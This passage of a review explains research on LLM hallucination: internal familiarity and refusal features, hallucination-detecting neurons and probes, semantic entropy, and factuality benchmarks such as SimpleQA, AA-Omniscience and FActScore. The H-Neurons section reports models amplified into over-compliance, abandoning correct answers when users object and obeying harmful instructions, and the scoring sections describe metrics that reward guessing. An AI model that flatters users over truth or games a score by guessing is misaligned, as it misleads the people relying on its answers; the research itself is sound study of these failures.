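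The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by weakening attention to the name in the parts of the network that fetch its attributes. The researchers found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the features also affected refusals in the assistant. Post-training therefore probably connected an existing familiarity signal to the new behaviour of refusing.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong answer before the model writes it. The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best feature in an older Gemma model scored 0.73. It also activates on news reports about details that have not been disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under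 investigation.

### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced related research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the network's computations with features, then drew graphs showing which features strengthened or suppressed others as the model produced a particular token.

Researchers gave the model the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin. When the prompt was the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with pickleball. When a user asked which sport he played, the assistant apologised and said it could not find a definite record of him. The graph for this apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switched on this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the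 "can't answer" features.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, the features for him activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

One example suggests how an assistant can hallucinate despite being trained to decline questions it can't answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known names and answers, which prevented the model from declining even though it didn't have a correct title to give. When researchers suppressed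 those features strongly enough, the model declined.

The account is plausible, but it rests on a few prompts in one model that is now old. The interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. In the smaller Gemma model, by contrast, the "unknown" direction had a large effect and the "known" direction a small one. Familiarity seems to influence refusals in both models, but it may not work through the same connections. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the tracing method to a mechanism that researchers already understood, so it checks the method but not this explanation of hallucination.

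### Familiar names and wrong facts

The false answer about Karpathy wasn't arbitrary, since he is known for work in the same field as the paper. Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied such errors systematically in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). Their example is Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". A model can recall this association and use it to answer correctly that he studied in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there.

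Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual questions each. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention from the person or thing in the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning it depended on what the model had learned about that subject. They called the rest unassociated. In Llama, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors (16%) were associated.

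The share was higher for popular subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages:

| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 29% of all errors in the highest group and about 1% in the lowest. People probably ask more about popular subjects, so associated errors may be more common in everyday use than in the test as a whole.

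Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling what it has learned, not whether the result is true. Some similarity between associated errors and correct answers is inevitable, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the subject as much as correct answers do. But the two also resembled each other in tests that didn't involve blocking attention, so the conclusion doesn't depend only on the definition.

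We expect the same difficulty with copied falsehoods. If a model has learned from many texts that Sydney is Australia's capital, a signal of recall should be strong when the model repeats the mistake.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

Other researchers have looked for the signal in neurons, the individual units of a network. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, collected correct and false answers to trivia questions from six models and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer. They then fitted a classifier with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero, so it used fewer than one neuron in 1,000. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifier classified 76.9% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for one built from the same number of random neurons.

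The classifiers were trained only on general trivia, but they also worked on biomedical questions. Most also worked on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an invented medicine. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose classifier got 43.1% of these right, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading document, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, or obey a harmful instruction. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. This would fit Anthropic's finding that a model has to overcome a default refusal before it answers. But the effects weren't always steady, and the researchers acknowledge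 that such strong amplification may push the network into states it doesn't normally reach.

The classifiers still detected hallucinations in the corresponding base models. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons acquire their role during pretraining. The features in Gemma 2 also seem to acquire their role then.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which should make detection easier. In Gemma 3 4B, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. The basic finding held, but its strength varied greatly with the type of question.

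Of the 22 neurons the classifier selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 correlated strongly with others it had left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier tends to keep one arbitrarily. Selections from resampled data overlapped only moderately, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Calling the selected neurons *the* hallucination neurons is therefore misleading, even if a small group of neurons is enough to detect hallucinations.

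Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and the medical model's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues interpret this as confirming that the neurons affect the model's behaviour, but the effect is small. They report that switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of its drop may have nothing to do with the particular neurons selected. It would also be odd if removing a cause of hallucination made answers less accurate. The model may have declined to answer more often, which would lower its accuracy because the grading rule they describe counts refusals as incorrect.

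### Asking the model how sure it is

Reading hidden states requires access to the network. It is simpler to ask the model about its own answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer questions, then showed them each question and answer and asked whether the answer was true. The probability a model assigned to "True" was its estimate of being right. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

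*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) cites this work as research on "self-knowledge", a language model's ability to recognise what it does and doesn't know. A developer can use this ability to set a threshold for answering. If the model's estimates of the chance that its answers are right are well calibrated, and the system answers only when the estimate is above 80%, more than 80% of its answers should be right.

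A model's stated confidence can nevertheless differ from the signals inside it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew particular names. It leaned towards "Yes" even for names about which it had got every fact wrong, although it had a feature that distinguished them from familiar names. Strengthening the features for familiar or unfamiliar names shifted its answers only slightly. A model that has learned a myth may also say it is true when asked.

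### Ten answers and three meanings

Researchers can also infer uncertainty from how much a model's answers vary when they repeat a question. Counting different wordings would be misleading, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, developed by Kuhn, Farquhar and their co-authors, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

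$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. A simple way to estimate it is to use the share of sampled answers with that meaning.

Suppose we ask a model for Australia's capital ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

$$H=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90\text{ nats}.$$

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing, and $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats, if each had a different meaning. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers would also score 2.30, even if they all meant Canberra.

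The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so six answers of Sydney and three of Canberra would also give 0.90. Ten answers of Sydney would give zero, the same as ten of Canberra. Semantic entropy is therefore good at detecting arbitrary guesses, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently.

Measuring semantic entropy also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to answer each question many times. Kossen and colleagues reduced the compute needed by training a small classifier to estimate semantic entropy from hidden states. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier is competitive with repeated sampling but somewhat less accurate.

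### Finding invented names in long answers

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one score for the whole answer isn't much use. Obeso and colleagues instead trained detectors to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have a clear start and end.

To get training data, the researchers had models write long answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. They also inserted known errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling system caught 80.6% of these errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Both the training labels and the test results are therefore fairly noisy.

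The simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes

$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b).$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $w$ and $b$ are learned from the labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The probe adds almost no computation. A stronger version also trains a small number of added parameters inside the network. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the stronger version 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

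The stronger probe caught about 72% of the invented entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them invented, it would flag about 14 invented entities and 8 supported ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false alarms.

Probes trained on long answers worked nearly as well on short trivia answers as probes trained on trivia. But probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. This matters because short answers are much easier to label, and most earlier detectors were trained on them.

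The probes transferred better between models. A probe trained on one model could usually detect invented entities in another model's text with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than in text from its own model. Obeso and colleagues infer that the probes mostly use general signs of factuality. At least part of the signal can't come from the writing model's internal uncertainty, because the reading model receives only the text. The signal may partly reflect whether the names are familiar to the reading model. Probes on larger models did better, as one would expect if wider knowledge helps.

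The focus on entities also leaves out errors in how real entities are connected. Karpathy, for example, exists, and so does the paper that Claude wrongly credited to him. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors are of this kind. Their probes did detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, with an AUC of about 0.88 for both Llama models they tested, so the probes evidently detect more than invented names.

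### From a warning to an abstention

A detector prevents a false answer only if the system acts on its warning. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by stopping Llama 3.3 70B as soon as the detector's score for any token passed a threshold and replacing the answer with an abstention. Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate but also blocked correct ones. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for ordinary use.

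Out of 1,000 questions, the unmonitored model would attempt about 800 and get at most 240 right. The stricter system would lose half of those correct answers, leaving at most 120. Someone who would act on a false answer might still prefer it, but the unmonitored model might be better for someone who checks every answer anyway.

Developers can also train the model to decline, but how well this works depends on the same internal differences. Cheang and colleagues trained models to decline questions that had led to hallucinations while still answering those they had got right. After training on unassociated errors, the models refused 82% of test questions of the same kind. The rate was only 33% for associated errors, because their hidden states looked so much like those for correct answers.

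## Measuring hallucination with short factual questions

Researchers can measure how often a model hallucinates only if they can check its claims. The simplest method is to ask short questions that each have one right answer and sort the replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. For example, the answer to "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" is Michio Sugeno, and a model can give that name, give another one, or decline to answer. The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which Obeso and colleagues used to evaluate their detector.

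### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote the questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was unacceptable because Chicago and the name of a law firm would both be right, but an annotator could ask "which city". The annotator then read four replies from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. This left 4,326 questions, about a third of which have dates as answers.

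To estimate how many faults remained, the researchers had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were right, 13 were the person's own mistakes, and 28 came from faults in the questions or the answer key. In one case, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Wei and his co-authors estimated the test's error rate at around 3%. The true rate may be higher, because this check would miss a faulty question if all three people relied on the same mistaken source.

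A ChatGPT model grades each reply by comparing it with the answer key. When asked which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a model should answer Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but tentatively adds that van Dijk scored too still counts as incorrect. The researchers read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader about only two.

### Scores that combine right and wrong answers

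Wei and colleagues summarise a model's results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions it got right, and the share of attempted questions it got right. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $t$ is the share attempted, the F-score simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{1+t}.$$

The following table gives some of their results, in percent, with the net score (correct minus incorrect) added:

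| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini have nearly the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. The F-score penalizes wrong answers lightly because one more guess adds 2 to the numerator if it is right and only 1 to the denominator either way. Guessing therefore raises the score whenever the chance of being right is above $F/2$, which is about 19% for GPT-4o. Wei and his co-authors, who credit Adam Kalai with pointing out the problem, warn that a model gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure, a much higher threshold than necessary.

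They suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and $-k$ for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $q$ then gains points on average only if $q-k(1-q)>0$, or

$$q>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k=1$, which gives the net score in the table, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 50% chance of being correct. With $k=9$, the threshold is 90%, and none of the models tested in 2024 would have scored above zero.

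Wei and colleagues also used the questions to test calibration. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the percentages were consistently higher than the models' accuracy. In a second test, they asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most frequent answer came up. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched how often the answer was right, so it was a better guide to accuracy than the model's stated confidence.

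### SimpleQA Verified

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reported that SimpleQA was repetitive and had more faulty answers than a reliable test should. For instance, 119 of its questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers, who work at Google, cut the test down to 1,000 questions:

| Reason for removing questions | Number removed |
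|---|---|
| Shared a source with another question | 1,231 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Source website restricts AI companies' use of its content | 809 |
| Balance of topics and answer types | 637 |
| Ambiguous, or sources conflict | 145 |
| Too easy | 73 |

Few of the questions were removed because of wrong answers, despite the new test's name. But the 145 ambiguous or disputed questions were 12% of the 1,218 left at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate for the whole test. The two teams used different criteria, which may explain some of the gap. Haas and his co-authors had also preferred to keep questions that three leading models all got wrong, which probably contributed to it.

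Keeping only the questions that a model failed raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model gets 90% of the other 980 right. It fails 98 sound questions and is marked wrong on all 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% of the original set to 17% of the 118 questions kept.

When the researchers removed disputed questions and accepted a range of values for numerical answers, the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4. They then discarded the easiest questions to leave future models room to improve, and the score fell to 55.6. That is almost the same as its 55.1 on the original test, partly because of how they chose the questions.

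### AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA's questions are largely about facts found in an encyclopaedia or on a fan site. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to test knowledge that people use at work. Their company, Artificial Analysis, released the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

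OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then filtered and revised them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 revised it to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Filtering removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of a particular page rather than of the subject. The researchers also tested models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 might favour related models.

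The models have no access to search or other tools. Their instructions say that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, so the test measures how well a model abstains when asked to. Users seldom add such an instruction, so they may well see more guessing.

Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the percentages of replies with these four grades, in that order, then

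$$\text{accuracy}=c,\qquad \text{net score}=c-i,\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}=\frac{i}{100-c}.$$

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch because only three models scored above zero. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

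### One set of answers, several error rates

The hallucination rate in these formulas is a share of the questions that a model did not get right, and it can be far higher than the share of all its answers that are wrong. In April 2026, the test's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, 57%, and a net score of 20. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, $57-20=37\%$. The remaining 6% were partial answers or abstentions. The same answers therefore give three different error rates:

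| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all its answers were wrong? | 37/100 | 37% |
| When its answer was simply right or wrong, how often was it wrong? | 37/94 | 39% |
| When it didn't get the answer right, how often did it give a wrong one? | 37/43 | 86% |

The 86% hallucination rate, as the test defines it, means that GPT-5.5 rarely declined to answer when it lacked the right answer, not that 86% of what it says is false. The 39% is a better guide to whether to believe an answer the model has given, but it applies only to questions as hard as these.

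The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison between models. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, less than a third of GPT-5.5's, because it was better at declining to answer. It also gave wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions than GPT-5.5 did, about 22%. But it got so few right that about 58% of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5.

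A model's hallucination rate can even rise while it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 100 right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 25 of the questions it declined and 5 of those it got wrong, it gets 70 right and 25 wrong, and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is now 25/30, or 83%.

Artificial Analysis has used "hallucination" with two denominators. Its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), said that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, which compares wrong answers with right ones among all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku fits that description, since it answered 22% of questions wrong and 16% right, but the announcement also praised it for having the lowest hallucination rate, which uses the other denominator.

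News reports often omit the denominator. Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. The April results page does list 22% for a version of Grok 4.20, but as a share of the questions it didn't get right. Its share of all questions must have been lower.

### Results up to November 2026

Scores on the first version of the test rose quickly. The leaders at launch come from Jackson and colleagues, those for April from the results page already mentioned, and those for September from a later edition of that page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*:

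| Date | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20 v2, 17% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |

No model leads on more than one measure. The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to how useful a model is. MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards, presumably reached a rate of 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it didn't know, and a model that small likely didn't know most of the answers.

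Measuring only accuracy can miss a large improvement. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 41% of questions incorrectly. The Decoder later reported that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower. Together with its net score of 33, this implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 55% of questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, reducing the number of wrong answers by almost half.

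In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In early November, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on the net score with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, with 46. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, 4%. Since Argon was not among the top three on the net score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

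Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) misread these results. It called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because Carbon had the highest net score, but Argon had a lower hallucination rate. It also took Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. But Carbon answered only about 5% of the questions wrong, and it fell short of 100 mostly because it declined or only partly answered many others.

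Voss gave Carbon's hallucination rate as 4.2%, without naming a denominator, but the results page lists 11%. Carbon's wrong answers made up about 4.6% of all questions, or at least 4.3% allowing for rounding, which is close to Voss's figure but doesn't match it. The figure fits Argon better, because 4.2% rounds to the 4% listed for Argon on the results page. Voss also described 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Voss probably confused the two Gemini models, but the article cites an update of 7 November, so Carbon's score may have changed instead.

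Artificial Analysis includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy now counts for 10% and the absence of hallucination for 5%. A model that declined every question would get the full 5%, even though its net score on the test would be zero. A model's standing therefore depends partly on how the company combines the measures.

### When the grader is wrong

All of these tests use a language model to grade replies, and its instructions don't always make clear how to grade one. In the original grading instructions for AA-Omniscience, one example counts "100.2 million" as correct when the answer key has 100 million. Another counts "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key has 28, because it gives more detail than necessary. A third example, meant to show that a reply can omit the unit, accepts a height of 1.75 when the key has 1.73 metres.

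The tests also treat hedging differently. In one AA-Omniscience example, the model replies that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the grader should mark the reply as not attempted. SimpleQA counts the similar reply about Weghorst and van Dijk as incorrect, though that reply doesn't begin by admitting ignorance. Still, a model that hedges a lot could get quite different error rates on the two tests just because of how they grade hedging.

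Haas and colleagues looked for difficult cases by running SimpleQA's grader ten times on each reply and reading the replies that received different grades. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The answer key listed 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Another asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The key listed seven, but the model replied that the exact number isn't stated in the show. This sounds like an abstention, but if the key is right, it is also a false claim about the show.

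Such cases may not affect the totals much. Jackson and his co-authors ran the test ten times on several models and found that the net score hardly varied, but a grader that makes the same mistake every time would also give stable scores. Changing the grader is a better check. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer grading model for AA-Omniscience and two other tests, and most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than a point. That index averages many tests, however, so the change on AA-Omniscience alone could have been larger.

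### Questions that models fail

The makers of these tests choose questions that models get wrong to delay saturation, which older sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had reached by 2024. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. A model that gets 95 out of 100 everyday questions right would score zero on a test made only of the other five.

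The selection can also be unfair to the models used in it. Wei and colleagues tested Claude to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models, and Claude didn't do well either. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test, FACTS Parametric, that is meant to be closer to what people ask. It starts from questions that have interested many users, although it too keeps only those that models find difficult. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, which was very probably in a model's training data, so a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model failed to recall a fact than that the fact was missing from its training data. These two causes are harder to separate with SimpleQA, because the answers to some of its questions appear on very few websites.

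### The same questions with search

Testing a model without search shows what it has stored, but many people now use assistants that search. The New York Times had the startup Oumi put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's search engine, which displays AI-written answers called AI Overviews. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Sims's *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* reports that Gemini 3 hallucinated 28% of the time without search in Google's own tests. If Google used similar questions and the same denominator, search removes about two thirds of the errors.

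Google fairly objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. If about 3% of the answer key is wrong, errors in the key might account for a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi counted as wrong. Oumi also used an AI model to check the answers, which could have added errors in either direction.

The second objection matters more for the claim in Sims's article that users could see over 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. This figure is 5 trillion searches a year multiplied by an error rate of 10%, then converted to an hourly rate. The calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as questions chosen because a model had failed them. The real number could still be in the millions, but we can't determine that from this kind of test.

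A correct short answer may also come with poor evidence. Oumi compared the correct answers with the pages Google linked to and found that the pages didn't fully support 37% of the answers in October and 56% in February. SimpleQA's grading would count all of these answers as correct.

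## Measuring hallucination in long answers, citations and conversations

A grader can mark a SimpleQA reply as correct or incorrect because the reply makes a single claim. A biography or a legal memo makes dozens of claims, and usually some are true, some are false and some are too vague to check. If a grader marked a whole biography incorrect for any error, a biography with one error would get the same score as one with twenty. Researchers therefore usually split a long answer into separate claims and check each one.

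### Checking a biography claim by claim

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary chemist: "Elena Marsh was a Scottish chemist, born in Dundee in 1901. She studied in Glasgow, taught in Leeds and won the Royal Medal in 1948. Her lectures were unforgettable."

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split such a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. They then look for each one in a trusted source, such as Wikipedia:

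| Atomic fact | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| She was Scottish | Yes |
| She was a chemist | Yes |
| She was born in Dundee | No, the source has Perth |
| She was born in 1901 | Yes |
| She studied in Glasgow | Yes |
| She taught in Leeds | Yes |
| She won the Royal Medal | No mention |
| She won it in 1948 | No mention |
| Her lectures were unforgettable | No, this is an opinion |

The score is the share of atomic facts that the source supports, here 5/9, or 56%. A model's FActScore is the average of these scores over all its answers, excluding requests it declined.

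*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the assumptions behind it. It should be indisputable whether the source supports a fact, all facts should matter equally, and the source shouldn't contradict itself. Even this short biography shows problems with these assumptions. A wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong profession would. The medal counts against the model twice because the method splits the award and its year into separate facts. As a single claim it would count once, and the score would be 5/8, or 63%. The model would also lose points for correctly mentioning a medal that the source omits.

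Min and colleagues hired people to check biographies of 183 real people in this way. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, an assistant that searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. All three models made more errors later in a biography, probably because they began with widely reported facts and because early errors led to others. These systems are long out of date, but later methods use the same basic procedure.

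The published scores also treat a statement as a failure if the annotators labelled it irrelevant. Of PerplexityAI's results, 64.9% were supported, 11.1% were unsupported, 14.8% were irrelevant, and the rest were refusals. Excluding the irrelevant statements would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%. Some irrelevant statements follow from an earlier false one, but PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the request.

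Biographies written by people scored well above those written by every model, but the comparison favored the human biographies because Min and colleagues took them from DBpedia, a database that draws its text from Wikipedia, and then checked them against Wikipedia.

### Rewarding a model for saying enough

FActScore measures precision, the share of claims that are right, but not recall, which is how much of the necessary information the answer includes. A model that wrote only "Elena Marsh was a Scottish chemist" would score 100% if that claim were right. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which another team published in 2024, extended claim-by-claim checking beyond biographies and came with a score that combines precision and recall.

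SAFE first extracts the claims and rewrites vague references, so that "she" becomes "Elena Marsh". It then drops claims that seem irrelevant and searches Google for evidence on the rest. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites a criticism that the relevance check also discards many claims that could be verified. VeriScore, a successor from the same year as SAFE, extracts only verifiable claims. It reads the surrounding sentences during extraction, so it doesn't need the rewriting step.

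*Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives VeriScore's version of the combined score. If an answer makes $A$ verifiable claims, the evidence supports $S$ of them, and a good answer should contain about $K$ correct claims, then

$$P=\frac{S}{A},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

VeriScore would ignore the opinion about Elena Marsh's lectures, which leaves eight claims. With $K=12$, three possible answers score as follows:

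| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elena Marsh was a Scottish chemist" | 2 | 2 | 100% | 17% | 29% |
| The biography above | 8 | 5 | 63% | 42% | 50% |
| A biography twice as long, with the same share of errors | 16 | 10 | 63% | 83% | 71% |

The longest answer scores highest although it has six unsupported claims instead of three. As long as $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to $F=2S/(A+K)$. This has the same form and weakness as SimpleQA's F-score, because adding a claim to the eight-claim biography raises its expected score if the claim has more than a 25% chance of being right.

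The choice of $K$ is also somewhat arbitrary. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) argues that $K$ doesn't reflect how many claims one could realistically expect, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. This seems better because readers can see whether a model improved by making fewer mistakes or by writing more.

Checking every claim with several searches is slow, so newer methods take shortcuts. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two. VeriFastScore uses a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass once it has the evidence. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when its own model is confident about a claim. Skipping the search is risky because a checker that has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer may confidently approve it.

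Questions about well-documented topics have also become too easy. On LongFact, the question set published with SAFE, models in the GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% even without searching the web.

### A real source that doesn't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) made the task harder by using questions on specialised subjects and requiring models to cite their sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns.

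Outside coding, the grader first checks whether the source cited for each claim exists and matches the details in the citation. It then reads the source, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one answer cites the SimpleQA paper and describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation is right, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

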